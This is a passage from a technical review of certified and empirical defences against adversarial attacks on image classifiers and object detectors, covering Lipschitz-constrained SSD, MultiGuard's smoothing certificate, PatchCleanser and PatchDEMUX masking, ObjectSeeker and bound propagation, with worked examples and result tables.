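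The budget for KITTI and LARD was also very small. The input images were 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and an ℓ2 change of 1 can alter only about 2% of the pixel values by one grey level each. LipSSD still lost most of its mAP on LARD under the two PGD attacks. It kept more of its mAP on KITTI, where it scored 64.9% under the vanishing attack at a budget of 3, compared with 1.6% for SSD.

The approach isn't limited to SSD. When the researchers applied the same constraints to FCOS, mAP on LARD under the vanishing attack rose from 5.2% to 82.4%, while clean mAP fell from 96.5% to 88.8%.

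In a further experiment on VOC, Lébé and colleagues combined SLipSSD with MTD's adversarial training. The training attacks targeted the classification and localisation losses, so the other four attacks were new to the models. At a test budget of 5, the results were:

| Attack | SSD with MTD | SLipSSD | SLipSSD with MTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 65.1 | 61.2 |
| Classification | 16.8 | 2.7 | 13.2 |
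| Localisation | 33.3 | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| DAG | 15.1 | 0.7 | 20.3 |
| Fabrication | 32.6 | 8.3 | 36.2 |
| Vanishing | 33.1 | 7.3 | 34.7 |
| Mislabelling | 38.4 | 13.6 | 53.7 |

On attacks not used in training, SLipSSD with adversarial training beat the adversarially trained SSD by up to 15 points for mislabelling, but by 5.2 points for DAG, 3.6 for fabrication and only 1.6 for vanishing. It did slightly worse than that SSD on the attacks used in training. Without adversarial training, SLipSSD was far less robust than the adversarially trained SSD, so its constraints could not replace adversarial training at this budget.

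The study does not test patches or attacks that hide a single object. A patch can easily have an ℓ2 norm in the tens, and at that size a Lipschitz constant of 1 or 3 places no useful limit on how much the scores can change.

LipSSD also takes about twice as long to train as SSD. It cannot start from ordinary pretrained weights, so it cannot use the existing adversarially trained backbones that helped so much in Li and colleagues' experiments. The method also does not extend to current transformer models. Jayasundara and colleagues note that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs, and how to constrain it is still an open problem.

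### Why LipSSD carries no certificate

For an image-level classifier, a Lipschitz constant can directly give a certificate. Suppose a multi-label network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 from the image to its logits, and "person" has a logit of 3. An attack with an ℓ2 length below 3 cannot push that logit below 0, so the label stays above a probability threshold of 0.5. The proof requires only one run of the network.

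LipSSD does not provide such a proof for its detections. The part of the network that predicts box coordinates is unconstrained, because researchers don't yet know how well Lipschitz networks can learn this kind of task. A small change to the image could therefore move a box until it overlaps the true one by less than 50%, even if the label's score hardly changed.

The filtering step can turn a tiny change in a score into a large change in the output, so constraining the box coordinates would not be enough. In the pedestrian example, suppose candidate B had a score of 0.89 instead of 0.6. Raising it by 0.02 would make the filter delete the correct box and keep the one that is too small. A certificate would have to rule out every such harmful swap among the candidates.

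Researchers have certified Lipschitz networks for classification and segmentation, and Lébé and colleagues see certified object detectors as future work. A multi-label classifier has no boxes to match or filter, so Lipschitz constraints should be easier to turn into a certificate for a classifier than for a detector, provided the network stays accurate enough on clean images.

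## The smoothing certificate used as a yardstick

A Lipschitz constant can certify a classifier in a single run, but only if the developer trained the network under tight constraints. Randomized smoothing works with any network, and MultiGuard was the first method to use it to certify a set of labels. MultiGuard's results on VOC 2007 give a lower bound on performance under every attack up to a stated size, so they are a natural standard for judging the empirical defences.

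### Label probability and certified intersection size

MultiGuard starts with an ordinary multi-label classifier and makes many copies of the image, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each. The classifier returns its k' highest-scoring labels for each noisy copy. The label probability pᵢ is the probability that label i is among them. Since every copy produces k' labels, the label probabilities add up to k'. MultiGuard returns the k labels with the largest probabilities.

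The numbers k' and k can differ. On VOC, Jia and colleagues used k' = 1 and k = 3, so the classifier predicted one label per copy and MultiGuard returned the three most frequent labels.

The certified intersection size e is the number of true labels sure to remain in MultiGuard's answer under any allowed attack:

|L ∩ g(x + δ)| ≥ e for every change δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ R

Here L is the set of true labels and g(x + δ) is the set of k labels that MultiGuard returns for the attacked image. Certified precision is e/k, certified recall is e/|L|, and certified F1 is 2e/(|L| + k). Researchers average each metric over the test images.

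### The theorem

An attack of length R shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by R/σ standard deviations. In the worst case for a true label, the copies that produce it all lie on the side that the attacker moves away from. Its probability p can then fall to

D(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. In the same way, the probability q of a wrong label can rise at most to U(q) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + R/σ). If R equals σ, a probability of 0.9 can fall to 0.61, and one of 0.5 can fall to 0.16.

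Suppose an image has d true labels and the defender wants to prove that at least e of them stay in the top k. If fewer than e stay, at least d − e + 1 true labels are outside the top k and at least k − e + 1 wrong labels are in it. Each of those wrong labels must then have a probability at least as high as that of every missing true label. The theorem rules this out by comparing the most probable of the missing true labels with the least probable of the wrong labels in the top k.

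Let p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … be lower bounds on the true labels' probabilities, q₁ ≥ q₂ ≥ … upper bounds on the wrong labels' probabilities, and s = k − e + 1. The certified intersection size is the largest e for which

max{ D(pₑ), max over u of (k'/u) · D(Pᵤ/k') } > min{ U(qₛ), min over v of (k'/v) · U(Qᵥ/k') }

Pᵤ is the sum of the u bounds starting at pₑ, with u running from 1 to d − e + 1. Qᵥ is the sum of the v bounds ending at qₛ, with v running from 1 to s. If no e satisfies the condition, the certified size is 0.

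The first term on each side treats a label on its own. The second treats several labels together, using the fact that the average of several numbers is never below the smallest or above the largest.

### A case with two true labels

Suppose a photograph shows a person and a dog, σ and R are both 0.5, and k' and k are both 1. "Person" and "dog" each have a probability of at least 0.45, and every other label has at most 0.05.

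Bounding each label separately certifies nothing here, because each true label's probability could fall to D(0.45) = 0.130 while a wrong label's could rise to U(0.05) = 0.260.

But the two true labels cannot both reach their worst case, because the classifier returns only one label per noisy copy and the same vulnerable copies cannot count toward both "person" and "dog". Together the two labels account for at least 90% of the copies, and the attack cannot reduce that share below D(0.9) = 0.611. At least one of them must therefore keep at least half of this, or 0.305. That exceeds 0.260, so a true label is sure to remain the most frequent. Treating the labels together certifies this up to a radius of about 0.54, compared with about 0.38 when they are treated separately.

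Raising k changes what the defender can prove about the same photograph:

| k | True labels guaranteed (e) | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

With k = 5, an attacker must get at least four wrong labels above a true label to push it out of the top five. The wrong labels have a combined probability of at most 0.389 after the attack, so the least probable of the four has at most 0.097. That is below the 0.130 that each true label is sure to keep.

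When e is 1, the certificate does not show which label survives. An attacker might still be able to hide the person, as long as the dog remains. To guarantee "person", the defender can apply the theorem with "person" as the only member of L, but "dog" then counts as a competing label and the defender loses the benefit of treating the two labels together. MultiGuard's average scores are therefore weak evidence about an attacker who wants to hide one chosen label.

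### Results on VOC 2007

MultiGuard extends an earlier certificate for single-label models. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, computed the radius within which one given label stays in the top k. For k = 1, this radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where q is the highest probability of any other label. To apply it to an image with several true labels, the MultiGuard team computed a radius for each one and counted how many exceeded R. This treats the true labels as each other's rivals. If "person" and "dog" both have a probability of exactly 0.45, the radius for each is zero.

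The main test used 500 randomly chosen VOC test images, with σ = 0.5, k' = 1 and k = 3. The classifier came from training with the asymmetric loss on noisy images, which made the certificates substantially stronger than training on clean images did. At R = 0.5, the certified scores were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-label method, extended | 24.3% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
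| MultiGuard without the joint terms | 23.6% | 48.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiGuard | 31.3% | 66.4% | 42.6% |

MultiGuard's advantage over the older method comes entirely from the joint terms. Without them it did slightly worse than that method, which already considers rival labels together but not the true labels. The recall figure comes from only 500 images, so its standard error could be as high as two percentage points, but MultiGuard's lead of almost 15 points is much larger.

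However, the extended method proves which labels will survive, while MultiGuard proves only how many will. For a defender worried about one particular label, the extended method's 51.6% is the more relevant recall figure.

The precision is low mostly because MultiGuard returns three labels for every image (k = 3). Even a perfect classifier that did this could reach only about 49% on VOC's training images. MultiGuard's 31.3% means that it guaranteed an average of 0.94 true labels per image. The researchers used k = 10 on the other two benchmarks, where a perfect classifier could average no more than about 29% (MS-COCO) and 24% (NUS-WIDE). However, a fixed k rules out attacks that hide every label or show all of them.

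The other settings trade clean performance against robustness. A larger σ lowers the scores at R = 0 but makes them fall more slowly as R grows. A larger k' raises the scores at R = 0 but makes them fall faster, because it gives the attacker more room to attack.

### Noisy copies and confidence

Nobody can compute the label probabilities of a deep network exactly, so the defender estimates them by counting. Jia and colleagues classified 1,000 noisy copies of each VOC image and used the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to bound a proportion from a count. They allowed a total error probability of α = 0.001 per image and divided it equally among VOC's 20 labels, leaving 0.00005 for each.

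The certificate for an image therefore holds with at least 99.9% confidence. The remaining uncertainty comes from the chance of an unlucky sample of noise, and a stronger attack does not increase it. Over 500 images, at most 0.5 are expected to have a faulty probability bound.

At a strict confidence level, small samples give loose lower bounds. If the classifier returns a label for exactly half of 1,000 copies, the lower bound on that label's probability is only about 0.44. With 100,000 copies, the default in the 2019 paper, it would be about 0.49. The example of the photograph with the person and the dog would be impossible with 1,000 copies, because each label would need about 512 of them to get a lower bound of 0.45. With 10,000 copies, each label would need about 4,700, which is possible.

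The number of copies also limits the radius that a defender can certify. A label that appears in all 1,000 copies has a lower bound of 0.990, which certifies it up to a radius of 1.17 when k' = k = 1 and σ = 0.5. Using 100,000 copies raises the limit to 1.86, about 60% higher, but takes 100 times as much computation. In the VOC experiments, adding more copies eventually made little difference.

These bounds apply to an ideal classifier that ranks labels by their exact probabilities. A real classifier ranks them by their counts, so it may return a different set when two labels are nearly tied. To handle this, the 2019 method runs a statistical test on labels in neighbouring ranks and declines to answer if any two are too close.

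### Work since MultiGuard

Later papers have reused MultiGuard's approach or reduced the computation that smoothing needs, but mostly for other tasks. For example, *PORE*, a 2023 paper on recommender systems, certifies how many of a user's recommended items stay in a given set when an attacker adds fake users.

The closest direct use is in watermarking. In *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) hid 30 bits in AI-generated images and treated each bit as a label, present if the bit is 1. They compared MultiGuard's certificate with regression smoothing, which measures the share of correct bits in each noisy copy and takes the median. If R equals σ, no attack can push this median below the 16th percentile for unattacked copies. Regression smoothing gave better certified results because it accounts for correlations between bits. It doesn't transfer directly to photographs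 because computing the share of correct bits requires the correct watermark, and a classifier doesn't know the true labels.

Guaranteeing average recall is a more promising route for multi-label classifiers. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) describes a method that needs only one noisy copy per image. The defender adds noise once to each image in a labelled calibration set and adjusts a threshold until the average share of missed labels is low enough. The smoothing bound then limits how far an attack can raise that average.

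The researchers tested this on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, where the items were pixels belonging to a class such as "car". They allowed an average miss rate of 15% under attack, with σ = 0.25 and R = 0.06. The smoothing formula then requires a miss rate of about 10% on noisy calibration images. Cars covered 5.4% of the average image, and the area marked as possibly containing a car grew from 8.3% without the robustness guarantee to 11.0% with it. Pedestrians covered 1.6%, and the area marked for them grew from 18.9% to 25.2%.

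The same calculation would work for missed labels, but nobody has reported it for a multi-label classifier. At MultiGuard's settings of σ = R = 0.5, guaranteeing an average recall of 85% would require a miss rate of at most about 2% on noisy images. A defender could reach that by lowering the threshold, but the classifier would then output many false labels. The guarantee is weaker than MultiGuard's because it covers average recall over images, not recall on each image. It also fails if the attacker knows in advance which noise the defender will add.

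In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, the same team (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) later reduced the computation needed for certification by replacing most of the noisy copies with a quick check. The check is calibrated so that, on average, it wrongly approves at most 5% of inputs under attack. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing took 2,000 runs of the network per image and certified 70.1% of images. The quick check took 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the label, and certified 56.1%. Using the full certificate only when the quick check failed took an average of 829 runs and approved 72.4%. These are single-label results at a much smaller radius than MultiGuard's, and they too hold only on average.

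Other work improves the bounds. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) groups classes to lose less from dividing the error probability among many labels, and uses the classifier's Lipschitz constant to certify larger radii. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) uses different noise for different outputs and combines their certificates. This works best when each output depends mainly on one part of the input, so it is poorly suited to image-level labels, since a person can appear anywhere in a photograph.

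## Certificates that need no added noise

MultiGuard's certificate relies on added noise and doesn't cover most patches. Without adding noise, a defender can either mask parts of the image with blank pixels, so that the attacker's pixels don't reach the network, or compute limits on how far each score can move. Both approaches give proofs that hold with certainty, not just with 99.9% confidence. Masking already works on large multi-label classifiers.

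### Masks that must cover the patch

The masking method comes from *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), a defence for single-label classifiers. The defender assumes a maximum patch size but does not know where the patch is, so for every possible location, at least one mask must cover the whole patch.

Take a row of six pixels, numbered 0 to 5, and a patch two pixels wide. Three masks, each three pixels wide and starting at pixels 0, 2 and 3, are enough, because any two neighbouring pixels lie together under at least one of them. In general, if the patch is p pixels wide and each mask starts s pixels after the last, the masks must have a width of

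m = p + s − 1

To use k masks along a side of n pixels, the defender sets s to (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up. For an image of 384 by 384 pixels and a square patch 55 pixels wide, which is 2% of the area, six masks per side gives s = 55 and m = 109. The full grid has 36 masks, each covering about 8% of the image. With two masks per side, each would cover about a third of the image.

### Why agreement proves a label safe

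Consider a yes/no question, such as whether the image contains a dog. PatchCleanser answers it in up to three steps:

1. The defender applies each of the 36 masks in turn and runs the classifier each time. If all the answers agree, that is the result.
2. If they disagree, the defender takes each mask that gave the minority answer and adds every mask in the grid to it, one at a time. If all the answers for one of these masks still agree with the minority answer, that is the result.
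3. If no minority mask passes this test, the majority answer is the result.

To certify a clean test image, the defender runs the classifier on it with every pair of masks applied. With 36 masks, this takes 666 runs, including one for each mask on its own. If every prediction is correct, no patch of the assumed size can change the result.

To see why, suppose the image shows a dog and passes this check, and an attacker then adds a patch. Some mask M covers the patch. With M applied, the attacked and clean images are identical, so the answer is "yes", and the first step cannot end in a unanimous "no".

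If "no" is the minority answer, the defender adds M to each mask that gave it. This hides the patch and produces a "yes", so "no" fails the test and the defender returns the majority answer, "yes". If "yes" is the minority answer, M is one of the minority masks. Adding any other mask to M still gives "yes", so "yes" passes the test.

The proof holds for any classifier and any patch content. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% accuracy on clean images and certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the area. Earlier certified defences, most of which limited each feature to a small part of the image, had reached only about 55% accuracy on clean images.

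The check requires the true label, so it works for evaluating a defence on a test set but not for determining whether the answer for a new photograph is safe.

### From one label to a set

Jacob and colleagues extended this to multi-label classifiers with PatchDEMUX, which treats each of MS-COCO's 80 labels as a separate yes/no question. It applies the three steps to each label separately, but the labels share the same masked images, so one run of the network provides an answer for every label.

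Certification also works label by label. The defender counts a true label as safe if the classifier finds it under every pair of masks, and an absent label as safe if the classifier never reports it. Every other label counts as an error:

certified precision = safe true labels / (safe true labels + unsafe absent labels)

certified recall = safe true labels / all true labels

Suppose a street photograph contains a person, a bicycle and a car. The defender can certify "person" and "car", along with 75 of the 77 absent labels. In the worst case, the attacker hides the bicycle and adds two false labels. Certified precision is then 2/4 = 0.50 and certified recall is 2/3.

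This certificate identifies which labels are safe, while MultiGuard's gives only the number of safe labels. It also applies to a threshold rule, so it covers attacks that hide every label or add many false ones.

### One patch can be in only one place

The label-by-label certificate combines the worst cases for all the labels, even when no single patch could cause them all. Suppose an image's true labels are "person", "bicycle" and "car". "Person" is vulnerable only to a patch at location A, while "bicycle" and "car" are vulnerable only to one at location B. None of the three can be certified on its own, but a patch at A can hide at most one of them and a patch at B at most two. The classifier will therefore still predict at least one true label, so certified recall is 1/3 instead of 0.

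Jacob and colleagues call this location-aware certification. With PatchCleanser, the masks serve as the locations:

1. For each true label that is not certified, the defender lists the masks at which it is vulnerable. If the classifier misses the label under a pair of masks, both masks go on the list.
2. For each mask, the defender counts how many labels list it.
3. The highest count is the largest number of these labels that one patch can hide.

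Suppose the classifier misses "person" only under masks A and B together, "bicycle" only under C and D together, and "car" only under D and E together. Mask D is in two of these pairs and every other mask is in one, so a patch can hide at most two of the three labels. The defender uses the same procedure to bound the number of false labels. Unlike the label-by-label certificate, this one does not show which of the vulnerable labels will survive, and it holds only if the attacker has a single patch.

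### Results on MS-COCO and VOC

The main tests used a vision transformer with 384 by 384 pixel inputs, a patch covering about 2% of the image and 36 masks. Average precision, in percent, was as follows:

| Dataset and network | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Certified, label by label | Certified, location-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, vision transformer | 91.1 | 85.3 | 41.8 | 44.9 |
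| MS-COCO, ResNet-based | 87.6 | 81.0 | 34.9 | 37.5 |
| VOC 2007, vision transformer | 96.1 | 92.6 | 54.9 | 56.0 |

These figures differ from the usual mAP because Jacob and colleagues pooled all labels and images before computing precision and recall. They also left out the part of the precision-recall curve below 25% recall, where precision is usually highest.

The location-aware figures are somewhat pessimistic because they combine the worst patch location for hidden labels with the worst one for false labels, even when the two differ. On MS-COCO, the certified figure was 46.0% against an attacker who places the patch only to hide labels and 49.5% against one who places it only to add labels.

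Certified precision falls quickly as certified recall rises. On MS-COCO it was 95.7% at 25% recall, 56.0% at 50% and 26.4% at 75%. Images have an average of 2.9 true labels, so at 50% recall the defender can guarantee about 1.5 true labels per image and at most about 1.1 false ones. At 75% recall, the attacker might add about six false labels. Precision falls because the defender has to lower the threshold so that true labels survive the masks, and many absent labels then exceed it under at least one pair of masks.

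Jacob and colleagues fine-tuned the MS-COCO model with Greedy Cutout, a method from *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) that covers each training image with a pair of masks chosen to cause a high loss. This raised location-aware certified average precision from 38.0% to 44.9%. The VOC model had no such training, so its figures could probably improve.

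Larger patches require larger masks, which weakens the certificate. These MS-COCO results are for the model without mask training:

| Patch size, share of image | Clean, defended | Certified, location-aware |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 85.7 | 51.2 |
| 2% | 83.8 | 38.0 |
| 8% | 80.1 | 19.7 |
| 32% | 70.0 | 6.2 |

### Small objects and running time

PatchDEMUX has the most trouble with small objects. In the example with 384 by 384 pixel images, at least one mask completely covers any object that fits inside a 55-pixel square. The classifier then has to infer the label from the surroundings or from another object of the same kind.

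If it cannot, the defence can fail without any attack. Suppose one mask hides the only bicycle in a clean photograph. With that mask, the classifier gives the minority answer, "no", and the bicycle stays hidden when more masks are added. "No" therefore passes the test in the second step, and the defence drops a correct label.

An attacker can also exploit this from anywhere in the image. If the patch is in a far corner, every mask that leaves it visible may give "no". The mask that covers the patch gives "yes", but adding the mask that hides the bicycle changes the result to "no", so "yes" fails the test. Location-aware certification can't help, because the mask that hides the bicycle fails in combination with every other mask, which puts all 36 on the list. This may explain why location-aware certification added only about three points on MS-COCO.

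*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) reports that over 44% of the objects in MS-COCO and 15% of those in VOC are smaller than a patch covering 0.6% of the image. This difference is probably one reason the certificates are stronger on VOC.

A similar problem affects traffic signs, where a small symbol in the centre often determines the class. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena and Verma, 2026) reports that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of images on the GTSRB traffic sign dataset with normally trained classifiers. Saxena and Verma then trained the classifier on images covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra emphasis on the centre. Accuracy measured under actual patch attacks, which is not a certified result, was 85.7% with this training and 74.6% without it.

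PatchDEMUX also needs a lot of computation. The undefended vision transformer took a median of 31 milliseconds per MS-COCO image, while PatchDEMUX took 5.7 seconds with 36 masks, about 180 times as long. Using 16 masks instead reduced the time to 1.9 seconds and lowered average precision by at most about two points. Answering for a single label took 1.5 seconds with 36 masks. Answering for all 80 labels takes longer because at least one of them is more likely to need many runs in the second step.

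PatchDEMUX can use other certified single-label defences in place of PatchCleanser, though Jacob and colleagues tested only PatchCleanser. Advances in single-label defences could therefore improve PatchDEMUX too. *PatchCURE* (2023) extends the two rounds of masking from the image to a network's intermediate features, so the earlier layers need to run only once. *CertMask* (2025) also uses masks.

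### Patch certificates for object detectors

Certificates for object detectors are relevant to label sets because a detector that can't miss a pedestrian also can't drop the label "person". Both main methods deal with patches that hide objects.

DetectorGuard runs an ordinary object detector alongside a second network that estimates where objects are. Each feature in the second network depends on a region of 33 by 33 pixels, and neighbouring regions are 8 pixels apart. A patch 32 pixels wide can therefore affect at most 8 by 8 of the 48 by 48 features, or about 3%. The defence also replaces negative evidence with zero, so an attacker trying to hide an object can at most reduce the affected features' evidence for it to zero.

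If the remaining evidence is strong enough, the second network is guaranteed to detect the object. DetectorGuard raises an alarm when this network finds a cluster of evidence that matches none of the ordinary detector's boxes. For a certified object, DetectorGuard therefore either detects part of the object or raises an alarm. It does not guarantee the correct label, and an attacker could trigger alarms to make the system unusable.

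*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that needs no alarm. The defender draws 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones across the image. For each line, the object detector runs once on each side with the other side masked, which adds 120 runs to the one on the full image. If a line misses the patch, one side of it is free of the patch, whatever the patch's size or shape. If the detector finds the object on that side of the clean image, it will find the same box in the attacked one.

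The defender then has to remove duplicate boxes without letting the attacker delete the good one. ObjectSeeker discards a box from a masked image only if a box with the same label from the full image covers more than 60% of it. Suppose the true box around a motorbike has area 100, and the detector finds its left half, with area 50, on a masked image. Any box that replaces this one must cover more than 30 units of it, so the output must include a motorbike box covering more than 30% of the true one.

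The table gives certified recall, in percent, for both methods with the object detector YOLOR and a square patch covering 1% of the image. The researchers set the confidence threshold so that YOLOR found 80% of the objects in clean VOC images and 60% in clean MS-COCO images. A "far" patch is more than 10% of the image's height and width away from the object.

| Method | Guarantees the label? | VOC: far | VOC: close | VOC: over the object | COCO: far | COCO: close | COCO: over the object |
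|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | no | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| ObjectSeeker | no | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 | 44.6 | 31.8 | 18.1 |
| ObjectSeeker | yes | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |

If the attacker can put the patch anywhere, the figures for a patch over the object apply. ObjectSeeker with labels then guarantees detection of only 18.0% of VOC objects and 15.5% of MS-COCO objects. An object counts as detected here if the box covers any part of it. Requiring more overlap lowers certified recall considerably in this setting.

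Both methods had little effect on performance on clean images. ObjectSeeker's average precision on VOC was 92.9%, compared with 94.3% for plain YOLOR, and DetectorGuard raised false alarms on 5.2% of clean VOC images. On a single GPU, DetectorGuard needs about twice the computation of the undefended detector, which is much less than ObjectSeeker needs. With eight GPUs and other optimisations, ObjectSeeker could process a VOC image in 40 milliseconds.

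Keeping only the labels from ObjectSeeker's boxes would give a certificate for a label set. The label "person" is certified if any one person in the image is certified, so recall per label could be higher than recall per object. The paper doesn't report recall per label. Precision would not be certified, because the proof covers only attacks that hide objects. ObjectSeeker may even make false labels easier to add, since a false box that appears on just one masked image can end up in the output.

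### Bounding every neuron

Masks do not protect against small changes spread over the whole image, because no mask can remove them all. Bound propagation handles such changes by computing, layer by layer, a range for each neuron that contains every value an attacker could cause. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, computes the lower limit of a weighted sum from the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. The upper limit is computed the opposite way.

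Suppose an image has two pixel values, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and the attacker can change each by at most 0.1. The network has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Since x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. The classifier has three labels and returns each label whose logit is above 0.

| Label | Logit | Clean value | Range from interval arithmetic | True range |
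|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| person | h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| car | h₂ − 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 to −0.1 | −0.5 to −0.1 |

If "dog" and "person" are the true labels, interval arithmetic proves that no attack can remove "dog" or add "car". It can't prove that "person" is safe, although the label is. The lower limit of −0.1 for "person" combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.7, and no image can meet both conditions. Certified precision is therefore 1 and certified recall is 0.5, although the true worst case for both is 1.

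Tighter methods include CROWN and DeepPoly, which *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) lists as alternatives to interval arithmetic. They track how each neuron depends on the input. In this example, the logit for "person" simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.5, which is never below 0.1, so the label is safe.

In a deep network, the excess width usually grows from layer to layer until the intervals are too wide to prove anything. Developers can train a network to keep its intervals narrow, but this restricts what it can learn. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) shows that a network with one hidden layer can always be completely robust, but interval arithmetic may be unable to prove it. The paper concludes that requiring a network to be provable in this way severely limits it.

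### From logit bounds to label sets

Under a threshold rule, the defender certifies each label separately, as in the example, and counts the safe labels, as in PatchDEMUX. Under a top-k rule, a label is safe if fewer than k other labels have an upper limit at or above its lower limit.

Bounding each label's logit separately can understate robustness even when each bound is exact, because the attacker has to use one image for all the labels. In the earlier adversarial training example with two conflicting labels, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 could remove either label but not both. Separate bounds would certify a recall of 0%. But the sum of the two logits can't fall below 0.4, so at least one of them stays positive and certified recall is 50%. A defender could get stronger certificates by bounding sums over groups of labels as well as individual logits.

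These steps are straightforward in theory, but no one appears to have published a bound-propagation certificate for a multi-label classifier of ordinary photographs. In their 2025 review of certified defences for multi-label classifiers, Jacob and colleagues name only MultiGuard and their own method.

Network size is a major obstacle. An early patch defence by Chiang and colleagues used interval bounds to certify single-label classifiers. According to Xiang and colleagues, its training required so much computation that it worked only for small models and low-resolution images. A classifier for MS-COCO needs a large network and high-resolution images because many of the objects are small.

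Researchers have applied bound propagation to object detection, but on simpler images. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) turn limits on a box's predicted coordinates into limits on its overlap with the true box. As with logits, bounding the intersection and union separately gives loose results. Suppose the true box runs from 0 to 10 along one axis, and each predicted edge can be off by up to 1. Dividing the smallest intersection, 8, by the largest union, 12, gives an overlap of 67%, but no single box produces both, and the true minimum is 80%. In tests on runway images and handwritten digits, the researchers' method did better than a simpler interval method.

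For street scenes with many objects, a proof would also have to cover the filtering of overlapping boxes, the same obstacle as in LipSSD. Certificates for segmentation are more developed, with methods for both patches and small ℓ2 changes, but they guarantee the classes of individual pixels, not the set of labels for an image.

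## Comparing measured robustness with certificates

On VOC 2007, Jia and colleagues guaranteed 66.4% recall with MultiGuard. On MS-COCO, Jacob and colleagues guaranteed 44.9% average precision with PatchDEMUX, and the best of the robust CLIP models kept 17.6% mAP under attack at four grey levels. Melacci and colleagues measured 60.7% accuracy on ANIMALS with their rule-based defence. Ranking these four scores would be meaningless because they come from different networks, images and attack budgets, and the 60.7% includes refused images as successes.

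Scores with the same name can also measure different things. Jia and colleagues compute recall for each image and then average it, while Jacob and colleagues pool the labels of all images before computing recall. Suppose the defender can certify the only true label of one image but none of the four true labels of another. Averaged recall is then 50%, and pooled recall is 20%. mAP is even harder to compare with a certificate because it depends on how images rank against each other, so a single image has no mAP to certify.

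### Upper and lower bounds

A model's worst-case recall lies between the lower bound given by a certificate and the upper bound given by an attack test. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes attack results as evidence that is stronger when the attack is stronger. Because an attacker can leave an image unchanged, recall on clean images is also an upper bound, though a weak one.

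These bounds prove that defence A is more robust than defence B only when A's certified score is higher than B's score under attack. Suppose A has a certified recall of 45% and a recall of 60% under attack, while B has no certificate and a recall of 70% under attack. B's true worst case could be anywhere from 0% to 70%, so the bounds don't settle which is more robust. If a new attack cut B's recall to 40%, which is below A's certified 45%, A would be proven more robust.

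Jacob and colleagues argue that PatchDEMUX needs no attack tests because its performance under any attack cannot fall below the certified figure. They are right about the guarantee, but the worst case on MS-COCO could still be anywhere between the certified 44.9% and the 85.3% the defended model scores on clean images. Attacking the defended model could narrow that range and show how much of the gap is a real loss in performance and how much comes from a loose proof.

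### Converting budgets

An image with d pixel values can change by up to ε in each of them under an ℓ∞ budget. The longest such change has an ℓ2 length of

ε × √d

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 therefore allows a uniform change of only 0.5/388 per value, or about 0.33 grey levels. Conversely, Mahmood and Elhamifar used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.004 for their attacks on label hierarchies, which allows an ℓ2 length of up to 1.55.

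MultiGuard's images were probably larger. Jia and colleagues state no input size, but they used the public code for the asymmetric loss, and Jacob and colleagues report that the network from that work takes images of 448 by 448 pixels. Doubling the side of an image doubles √d, to 776. At that size, MultiGuard's radius of 0.5 covers a uniform change of only 0.16 grey levels, and the 0.004 attack can reach a length of 3.10.

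| Published budget | Largest ℓ2 length at 224 × 224 | Largest ℓ2 length at 448 × 448 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 of 0.5 (MultiGuard) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ of 0.004 (attacks on label hierarchies) | 1.55 | 3.10 |
| ℓ∞ of 4/255 (chest X-rays, robust CLIP) | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| ℓ∞ of 8/255 (object detectors on VOC) | 12.2 | 24.3 |
| Patch covering 2%, black turned white | 55 | 110 |

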